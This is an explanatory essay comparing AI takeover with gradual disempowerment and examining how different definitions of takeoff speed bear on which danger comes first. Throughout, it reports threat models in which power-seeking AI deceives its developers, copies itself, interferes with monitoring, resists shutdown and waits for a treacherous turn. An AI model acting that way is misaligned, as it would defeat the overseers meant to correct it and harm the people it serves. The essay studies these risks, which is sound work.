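# Takeoff speed and the ranking of AI takeover against gradual disempowerment

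## Two ways humans could lose control to AI

Humans would lose control to artificial intelligence if they could no longer steer their own affairs because AI systems made the important decisions and people could not take back the power to make them. Researchers who take the possibility seriously describe two main ways it could happen. In an AI takeover, systems with goals of their own seize control from humans by force, deception or both. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture because it does the work better or more cheaply, and humans lose influence as they are needed less, without any seizure of control.

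Neither route has to end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might stay numerous and prosperous but lose their say in where civilisation goes. It calls this loss permanent if people can no longer challenge decisions or change the rules under which AI operates, and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Handing work to machines does not meet these conditions by itself. For example, a government that lets software assess tax returns can go back to human inspectors, and the worry starts when it no longer can. People who accept that both dangers are real still disagree about which comes first, and much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

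### Takeover

The worry about AI takeover starts from an ordinary fault, in which a system is good at pursuing a goal that is not quite the one its makers intended. Carlsmith (2021), then a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined misaligned behaviour in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, rather than from incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share is failing at the right task, while one that trades skilfully in pursuit of something its owners never asked for is misaligned. Carlsmith compares the first to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the second to one who steals from the company.

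Most misalignment would be a nuisance or a local disaster. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's future. The system would be power-seeking, in Carlsmith's sense, if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying the favoured town, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. He uses the term for active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

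The usual reason to expect the second kind of behaviour from a system with the first kind of flaw is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system is working towards, it will get further if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites its objectives, and if it has more money and computing power, so it could seek these things without malice. Carlsmith applies the thesis only to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to predict what power would gain them.

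Carlsmith's small-scale example of the tendency is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated players. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps in the game, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the barricade, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. The game is a simplified setting, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the behavior involved, but the players did learn to control resources without any direct reward for doing so.

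One objection is that people are capable planners too, yet most do not spend their lives grabbing power. Carlsmith replies that this is mostly because of what they would have to give up to get it. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, a weak AI system's restraint is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. He allows that training might produce systems that never consider plans involving a power grab, but suspects it would be tricky to make a system that sees the advantage of power and reliably declines to pursue it.

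Researchers still dispute how well the thesis supports the takeover argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case relatively strong but the evidence from the real systems of that year weak. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more critical of the theory. He examines the leading informal defence and the mathematical theorems meant to support it, and concludes that neither establishes the thesis in a form strong enough for the takeover argument.

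If the thesis holds, a misaligned AI differs from other technological accidents, such as radioactive contamination, because it works against the people trying to fix it. A power-seeking system might mislead its developers about its goals, copy itself to other machines or interfere with monitoring. Takeover scenarios therefore often include a period of deception, in which the system behaves well because it could not yet win an open conflict.

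A decisive strategic advantage would end that period. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete domination of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the time, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world can also be much harder than destroying it, since the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks. An AI with such a lead would no longer have reason to bargain or pretend, because no coalition of governments could switch it off or take back what it controlled. The United States arguably came near such a position after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, but did not use it to dominate the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold humans back in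 this situation would not hold back an artificial system. One example is people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a single AI system taking control. In its last steps, power-seeking by many systems adds up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. So although he defended the argument carefully, he expected at least one of its steps to fail.

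### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if every AI system faithfully does what its owner asks.

Their central claim is about why societies have served people as well as they have. Part of the reason is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. The more important reason, they suspect, is that economies, states and cultures need human labour and thought, so anyone who wants a rich economy or a strong state has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This second safeguard is easy to miss because every society so far has had it. AI that could replace people in most kinds of work would remove it, and would also weaken the deliberate safeguards, because a strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves very little.

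The mechanism is easier to follow in an imaginary country with regular elections, a free press and a government funded mainly by income tax.

People in the imaginary country lose control of its economy first, though nobody there would say anything was going wrong. Today's economies consist largely of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex work, but AI could take over that work too. In the imaginary country, firms hand their accounts and logistics to AI, and later their investment decisions. A firm that keeps people in charge of everything loses ground to rivals that do not. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing it runs on, whereas a human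 expert takes years to train and is subject to payroll taxes and employment law. Students stop preparing for jobs that look likely to disappear, which makes the next round of automation easier. At first, workers may well lose out to other people, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that humans will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone.

As wages become a smaller share of the economy, so does income tax revenue. Parliament responds sensibly by taxing the profits of AI companies and paying every citizen an allowance.

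Citizens may be richer than ever at this point. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth but their share of economic influence shrinks, and more and more production goes to purposes no human chose, such as computing infrastructure for other AI systems. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy on paper.

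The tax then changes the state. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating that need as a main reason why states became more responsive to the people they govern. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their people, and can use their revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which show instead that a state can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. The imaginary country is heading towards something similar.

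Unlike oil states, though, a country with capable AI might not need human police, a difference to which Kulveit and colleagues give a good deal of weight. Soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can bend cruel rules, so a government that treats its population too badly risks losing the people who enforce its orders. Automated police and border guards remove that risk, and better surveillance lets the state head off protests before they grow. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need AI to find out what their obligations are. The imaginary country still holds elections, but its government now loses much less by ignoring the results.

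Culture is the hardest domain to picture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread from host to host, some helping the people who adopt them and others exploiting them. Until now all the hosts have been human, which limited the damage because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Once AI systems write the songs, recommend the news and keep people company, ideas can spread because they suit the machines that pass them on, and an ideology that harms people can survive without healthy people to spread it. In the imaginary country, most citizens come to hear about politics from AI companions, whose makers also pay most of the country's taxes.

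*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It offers social media as proof that algorithms can already shift elections and erode trust, but its only source for this is a 2014 essay, which is weak support for such a large claim. Kulveit and colleagues do not commit to an order in which culture and other parts of society would be affected.

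Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one domain will correct another, as voters do when they rein in companies. Powerful actors in one domain can use their influence to shape the others, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one domain can also create a problem in another. The imaginary parliament's tax on AI profits protected citizens' incomes, but it made them dependent on the government for money, when the government had previously depended on them. Asking the state to police AI companions would give it more control over what citizens hear, and giving voters more direct power over the state would leave policy more exposed to what the companions tell them. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence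 to work mostly as stopgaps. Countries that adopt such limits may fall behind economically as others go ahead without them.

None of this requires anyone to behave badly, or even to notice. In *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well, so others copy them. Later, a company board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service find that they no longer understand the systems behind it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that when societies slide like this, organised opposition forms.

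### How the two differ

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does any AI intend it? | Yes, as a means to its own goals | Not necessarily; firms, officials and users follow their own incentives |
| How many actors? | One system, or several whose gains add up | Very many people and institutions, and the AI systems they adopt |
| How visible is it? | Hidden at first, unmistakable at the end | In plain view, but it can look like prosperity |
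| When is it irreversible? | When humans can no longer defeat or switch off the systems | When no one in power needs people any more and people cannot force a change |
| How long does it take? | Possibly very short, though not in every account | Probably years or decades |

The point of no return is far easier to locate in the first column. In the imaginary country no single day qualifies, because each step is reversible when parliament takes it. For example, parliament could reverse the automation of the tax office in its first year at modest cost. Twenty years on, the budget depends on AI profits, the ministry employs nobody who remembers how to do the work, and the police force has nobody left who might refuse an order.

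A year before Kulveit and colleagues, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Decisive risk is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently cripple its potential. It has a single source, a superintelligent system with global reach that accelerates in one direction. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. These disruptions have many sources, and the damage from each spreads through particular institutions and worsens the damage from the others. In her example, set in 2040, fake media, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have already weakened the world when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial crashes, riots and wars follow.

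Her slow path therefore ends in a crash that everyone can see. The path that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't have to include one, and the imaginary country might have record growth in the year its citizens lose their last means of changing course. So "gradual" covers two rather different scenarios, and people would get a much clearer warning in hers, even if it came too late.

The least precise part of the comparison is how long each process would take. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable. They quote Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a slow erosion of human values might take a relatively long time, but that near-term choices could decide whether it happens. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths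 between 2040 and 2050, so by "gradually" he means over a decade or two. Carlsmith says explicitly that his argument about takeover does not depend on an abrupt leap in AI capability, so a takeover need not be sudden.

Even so, speed might matter a great deal. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it the takeoff. If the takeoff is short, systems capable of a takeover could arrive while people still run most offices, ministries and newsrooms, and gradual disempowerment would hardly have begun. Some conclude that gradual disempowerment is a danger only if AI progress is slow, and that takeover should rank first otherwise. That conclusion assumes that the time each process needs decides which should rank first, an assumption that is easy to overlook and open to question.

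## What takeoff speed and timelines measure

Whether a takeoff counts as short depends on its start point, its end point and what is measured between them. Researchers have chosen these differently but used the same two words, fast and slow, for the results.

In everyday usage, "fast" can also describe how quickly AI is improving now, which adds to the confusion. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group METR that AI development at the company Anthropic is running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. That is a rate of progress, whereas takeoff speed usually means the time between two milestones, so a faster takeoff has a smaller number.

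### Where the clock starts and stops

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. He sorted takeoffs by duration, as the research group AI Impacts notes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate, and one that remade civilisation in five years would count only as moderate.

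It is also hard to say when takeoff starts on his definition. AI systems already beat every human at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so there may be no single day when AI reaches human level.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, avoided this problem in 2018 by measuring the economy. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, and at that rate it would take over 20 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubles in a single year, it has also doubled over any four years that include that year.

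The test depends on AI's share of the economy as well as on how steadily the technology improves. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and start to matter only when it is about to transform everything. The takeoff would then be fast as measured by GDP, even though the technology had improved slowly.

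Christiano's reply to that post used a simple model in which AI can do any work that humans do. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total rose from about 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was 12.5. The economy would have grown by about an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. The dividing line in this model is therefore AI output growing about threefold a year.

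*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* raises the more basic objection that humans could pass a point of no return before economic growth speeds up. GDP statistics would then record the takeoff too late to be useful.

Tom Davidson measured capability instead, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought that 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% AI might already be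 transforming the world.

He estimated the length of this interval from how much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) would have to grow and how fast it would grow. His best guess was that training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them. If human investment alone drove progress, developers would reach that increase in about eight years. Counting the help that AI gives to its own development cut the estimate to five years, and allowing for uncertainty about the inputs brought the median down to three. He put a 10% chance on less than about four months and another 10% on more than 20 years.

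The answer also depends on which tasks Davidson counts. His median was three years for tasks across the whole economy but five for tasks in AI research and development. He expected AI to become useful in research and development first, so that period starts earlier.

Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, because AI that could do all cognitive work as well as a professional is close to what Bostrom meant by human-level AI. Davidson guessed that the remaining step to superintelligence would take less than a year, so people who quote "three years" and "under a year" from Davidson may be describing consecutive parts of the same forecast.

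All of these figures concern what AI could do. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. He guessed that if AI were aligned, going from use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95% would take about ten years, because firms adopt technology slowly and workers resist being replaced. He expected misaligned AI to have a faster impact, which could jump once the systems no longer depended on people to deploy them. The distinction matters for ranking the two dangers because a takeover depends mainly on what AI systems can do, whereas gradual disempowerment depends on how much work people have handed to them.

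The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones inside AI companies. The first is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly as the point where a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The last is artificial superintelligence, which *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

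The coder and researcher milestones describe a choice that a company would make if it had to, so a company could reach either without dismissing anyone. This makes the milestones easy to picture but hard to measure. One common measure of AI coding ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

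### What Christiano and Yudkowsky meant by "slow"

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, in which someone builds a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and people put it to use. Superintelligence would then arrive in an economy already growing at unheard-of rates. On the opposing view, weaker systems make little difference, and superintelligence arrives in a world that still looks fairly normal. Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He expected even a slow takeoff to last only a few years, with the world changing so quickly that people could easily fail to keep up, though many readers have taken "slow" to mean that the world would have plenty of time.

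Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone, called this wording disingenuous when the two discussed it in September 2021. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date than he does. Those effects come "sooner" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides disagree about when that is.

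Suppose one person expects AI to transform the economy in 2040 and superintelligence to follow in 2045, while another expects very little to happen until superintelligence arrives in 2035. The first person expects five years of warning and the second expects none, which is what Christiano meant by "sooner". But the first person also expects the great changes to begin five years later than the second does, which is Yudkowsky's complaint. I think Yudkowsky is right about the wording, since "sooner" normally refers to calendar dates, but Christiano's point about how much warning people get still stands.

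Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of the fast-takeoff view, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% until everyone died. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep even impressive AI from moving GDP much. His view qualifies as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test only if the AI's later use of the solar system counts as economic output. He was willing to count it but did not think doing so captured his view.

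*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the two positions as "soft" and "hard" takeoff, which fits the disagreement better, although Christiano gave some weight to both outcomes. Around the time of the debate, he put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at about 30% and the chance of Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario at perhaps 10–20%, so his definition of "fast" covered considerably more than that scenario.

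### Progress can be smooth and still very fast

A takeoff is continuous if AI improves without sudden jumps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists speed and continuity as separate factors, though people often use "gradual" to cover both.

In Christiano's view, a takeoff can be both continuous and fast. In the 2021 discussion he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a single year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. Real research would run into limits long before then. Still, the process would look explosive to anyone living through it, even though each step follows from the last without a leap. Davidson likewise put about a 15% chance on a takeoff of less than a year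 even if progress was continuous throughout.

A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow. One discovery might let a laboratory go from weak systems to human-level AI in a month, but progress from there to superintelligence might take another 30 years.

Yudkowsky also argued that something can change smoothly while its effects change abruptly. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 further neutrons, and grows if the average is 1.001. He thought AI deception might work the same way. A system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because its operators might catch it, while a system that could hide everything could act.

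Christiano disagreed that this made AI's overall effect unpredictable. He expected AI systems to overtake human researchers when the two were about equally productive, rather than long after AI had become vastly better. The time to takeoff would then depend on how long AI took to double its impact around that point, which he guessed was about a year rather than weeks. The two could agree that computing power and algorithms improve smoothly and still disagree about whether the effects would be smooth.

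### How many leaders there are

Polarity describes how many actors hold the lead. An outcome is unipolar if one company, government or AI system gets far enough ahead to set the terms for everyone else, and multipolar if several remain strong enough to constrain each other.

Takeoff speed affects polarity because a lead gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes before the rival has started, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts ten years, the rival reaches each stage only slightly later and can prepare for the leader's next moves. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* associates a slow takeoff with the usual messy political and economic competition, where there are many chances to influence events and nobody is in charge.

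This is only a tendency. Three companies that are about equally advanced could go through a very fast takeoff together, and so could a company and a foreign government that had stolen its models. Conversely, a state could force its AI companies into one project and keep rivals from buying advanced chips, and so stay the sole leader throughout a 20-year takeoff.

### Timelines

Timelines measure how long it will take AI to reach some milestone, while takeoff speed measures how quickly AI progresses after that. Forecasters differ about where one ends and the other begins. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts the time to an Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher as timelines, and the time from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence and beyond as takeoff. Davidson measures takeoff from 20% automation, so he would count part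 of METR's timelines as takeoff. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that people in the late 2026 debate gave dates for different things.

A person can expect AI to arrive soon and then advance slowly, or to arrive late and then advance very fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the possibilities in a two-by-two grid and said many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. This seems odd, because more time before AI arrives should help. The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt to make the strongest case for the idea, and does not fully endorse it.

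The post accepts that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be better still, if people could count on getting one, but argues that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. One reason is that only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about AI risk, so they might coordinate more easily than whoever came later. Another is compute overhang, which is existing computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If developers stop training large models for ten years while chip factories keep running, the next large model can be far larger than the last. Steady development would use the added computing power as it became available.

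Even if this is right, short timelines leave less time overall, so the post also has to argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers could test safety methods on powerful systems instead of guessing what those systems would be like, and governments tend to act only once a problem is visible.

Commenters on the post objected that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Another commenter pointed out that takeoff speed and timelines aren't independent, since a slow takeoff can shorten timelines. If useful AI comes out early and helps researchers build better AI, superintelligence arrives earlier than it would if nobody used AI until it was fully developed.

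Christiano's test links takeoff speed to timelines more strongly. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2029 and world output doubles that year. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2025 through 2028, or over an earlier four-year period. With ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by nearly 90% over 2027 and 2028 combined. Very short timelines therefore almost guarantee a "fast" takeoff by this test, however smoothly AI capabilities improve. This matters more in practice now that Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster capability gains within a year or two.

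### One forecast, several verdicts

Suppose two people agree that AI will match the best human researchers on a certain date, and that superintelligence will follow exactly three years later.

The takeoff is moderate under Bostrom's classification. It lasts three years by the AI Futures Project's milestones if we treat the starting point as a Superhuman AI Researcher, but those milestones don't include a rule for whether that is fast.

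The result of Christiano's test depends on how widely the economy adopts AI. Suppose world output doubles in the year after superintelligence arrives. If firms adopt AI eagerly and the economy grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and then 35% in the four years before superintelligence, output more than doubles over those years, and the takeoff is slow. If AI companies instead keep their best systems for their own research, growth might be 3%, 4%, 6% and then 10%. Output would then rise by only a quarter, and the takeoff would be fast, even if the AI were equally capable in both cases.

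Davidson's measure needs two more dates. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks two years before it matched the best researchers, and all of them one year after. His takeoff would also last three years, but it would end two years before superintelligence. He expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than half that long.

| Measure | What it times in the example | Result |
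|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Three years, moderate |
| Christiano, with wide early adoption | Growth in world output | Slow |
| Christiano, with AI kept inside companies | Growth in world output | Fast |
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years, starting two years earlier |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence | Three years, no label |

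The two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether the takeoff is fast. One works in government, where an important law can take three years to pass and longer to enforce, so she calls it fast. The other is a safety researcher who had feared that superintelligence would arrive within days of human-level AI. He calls it slow because he would have three years to study increasingly capable systems. If they argued about whether to prepare for a fast takeoff, they might not notice that they were preparing for the same takeoff.

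## The argument that a fast takeoff puts takeover first

Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people would gradually lose influence and still think a misaligned AI system will take control first. This view depends on gradual disempowerment taking longer than it takes for an AI system to become able to seize control. The argument has four premises.

1. Gradual disempowerment takes years, because it happens through the widespread use of AI in firms, governments and culture.
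2. In a fast takeoff, AI that could take control from humans arrives within months of AI that could replace people across society.
3. That AI is misaligned, tries to take control and soon succeeds.
4. A successful takeover ends the slower process, because humans then have no influence left to lose.

If all four are true, takeover comes before gradual disempowerment in a fast takeoff.

### Who has argued this

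The most direct statements of the argument are two comments in online discussions of AI risk. One appeared under a post whose author saw no need to fear superintelligence because markets already are one and humanity has survived them for centuries. A reader replied with a story much like gradual disempowerment, in which AI-run companies outcompete poor people first, which the rich do not mind, and keep winning until they can buy the farmland that feeds everyone and build servers on it. Another participant praised this as "exploratory engineering", a study of what a technology would make possible, but did not expect events to go that way. This participant thought the story would begin only a few months before someone built superintelligence, which would then have no reason to let the rest of it happen.

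Showing that AI-run companies could squeeze people out is exploratory engineering, and it stays sound even if something else happens first, but a forecast that they will do so does not. The reader who told the story insisted that it was a forecast and that most futures would go this way, so the two did disagree.

The comment leaves open whether the superintelligence is hostile. One that did what its developers wanted might also stop gradual disempowerment, for instance by helping governments agree on limits to automation. So the comment gives a reason to think that gradual disempowerment would not finish in a fast takeoff, but the conclusion that takeover would happen instead also depends on the premise about misalignment.

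The other comment is about people who doubt that superintelligence can appear suddenly. They expect AI to become dangerous in limited ways first and overwhelmingly powerful perhaps 20 years later, which would leave time to deal with problems as they come up. The commenter considers gradual disempowerment a relevant warning for these people, but thinks their outlook is open to dispute. The commenter also worries that people who think they have 20 years are much more tolerant of AI development that continues without limits, so the two pictures of the danger lead to different policies.

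thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts a similar order of events but draws a different lesson from it. Gradual disempowerment is the baseline there "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. Other disasters could come earlier and faster, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails. Someone can therefore believe that takeover would come first if it came at all, and still expect humans to lose control gradually if it doesn't.

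### Duvenaud's concession

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that described gradual disempowerment, has granted that speed counts against the scenario. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic doubted that humans would lose control if every AI system was aligned with its user. Duvenaud replied that the paper was largely about what would follow from a sustained period of technological unemployment, in which machines do the work that people used to do. Without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, he wrote, civilisation would serve human interests more and more poorly during such a period, and people would find this hard to resist. He added that anyone who expects faster change than this would have "a good objection to the plausibility of this scenario".

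The critic's objection was about alignment, and Duvenaud brought up speed himself. His concession is narrower than the four-premise argument. He granted that fast change would make one scenario less plausible, but he did not say how fast the change would have to be, or that a misaligned AI would take over instead. He was writing a comment, and his co-authors may not all agree with it.

In the same reply, Duvenaud still argued that the misalignment of civilisation may be a second alignment problem, separate from aligning individual AI systems. He imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want the system to care about world peace and others want it to put domestic interests first, so its instructions are muddled. It never achieves cooperation between countries, and factions inside the government compete to rewrite its instructions. Eventually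 it serves the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses their influence.

This example may not require a decade of unemployment. A government could deploy such a system in an afternoon, and the fight over its instructions might last months. If so, the first premise holds for the scenario in the paper but not for the wider danger Duvenaud has in mind. Whether faster AI also shortens gradual disempowerment is a large, separate question.

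Duvenaud also replied to the critic's worry that people would use AI to grab power for themselves. The slower things change, he wrote, the harder it becomes to tell a selfish power grab from an effort to grow so that rivals don't overtake you. He asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. In a takeoff lasting weeks, a group that seized control would probably be easy to identify, whereas over 20 years the same transfer of power might happen entirely through ordinary business decisions.

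### What the other premises require

The claim that AI capable of takeover will arrive within months depends mostly on whether AI can do AI research. If each generation of systems is better at building its successor, progress could accelerate until someone has superintelligence. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes this as almost the default story of AI progress and the strategy of those pursuing it, but argues that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence.

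Reed could be right about that without refuting the premise. An AI system might take over by being exceptional in a few areas, such as hacking and persuasion, while remaining mediocre in others.

The premise could also be false in a fast takeoff. Firms and ministries could spend eight years handing work to AI systems that are useful but unable to seize control, before a three-month takeoff produces one that can. Gradual disempowerment would then have an eight-year start and might be nearly complete. The forum commenter avoids this problem by assuming that AI will begin to replace people on a large scale only a few months before superintelligence. That assumption is about how capable AI must be before organisations can do without people, and it does not follow from the speed of the takeoff.

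Researchers disagree widely about whether the AI would be misaligned and act on it. *The Problem* reports the view of the research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. People who share that view can treat the premise as close to certain. Carlsmith puts the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, which is far lower. His estimate includes futures in which nobody builds such systems by 2070, so it would be higher for a world that has them, but someone with his numbers still could not assume that a takeover will interrupt gradual disempowerment.

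Misalignment alone would not be enough to put takeover first, either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a distinct version of the danger in which AI systems are misaligned to an intermediate degree but do not seek power. They might, for example, give officials advice that looks good on every measure but slowly makes things worse. The post considers this version worth some consideration, but says only that it may be plausible. If it did happen, misalignment would drive gradual disempowerment, and no takeover would interrupt it.

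The last premise, that a takeover ends the slower process, is close to true by definition, though some cases are odd. An AI in full control might, for convenience, leave parliaments sitting and people in their jobs for years. This could look exactly like gradual disempowerment to the people living through it, but it would count as a takeover because the AI would be deciding how much influence they kept. The effect of a failed takeover is harder to predict. Governments might respond by banning AI from important decisions, which would halt the slower process, or by giving more power to the AI systems that had helped to defeat the attempt.

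### Coming first, being likelier and deserving more work

Even if all four premises are true, they support only a conclusion about order. Some people also conclude that gradual disempowerment deserves little work, but that conclusion requires further assumptions.

One participant in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues wrote that only 1% to 10% of the AI safety community should work on gradual disempowerment. The main reason given was that a small community should spend its effort on preventing a treacherous turn, in which an AI that has been cooperating suddenly turns against humanity. The commenter argued that most of the world would never get a chance to work on that problem, because people would recognise it only once it had happened. This argument has little to do with takeoff speed, since people could accept or reject it whether they expected a fast or a slow takeoff.

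How to divide effort between takeover and gradual disempowerment depends on more than which comes first. Duvenaud has written that the risk of a treacherous turn is still underfunded in absolute terms. He also considers gradual disempowerment much less "shovel-ready", meaning that researchers have fewer projects they could start immediately. Another of the paper's co-authors said in the discussion that much of their interest in gradual disempowerment comes from thinking that it makes takeover more likely, roughly as races between developers do. If that is right, work on gradual disempowerment could help even if takeover comes first.

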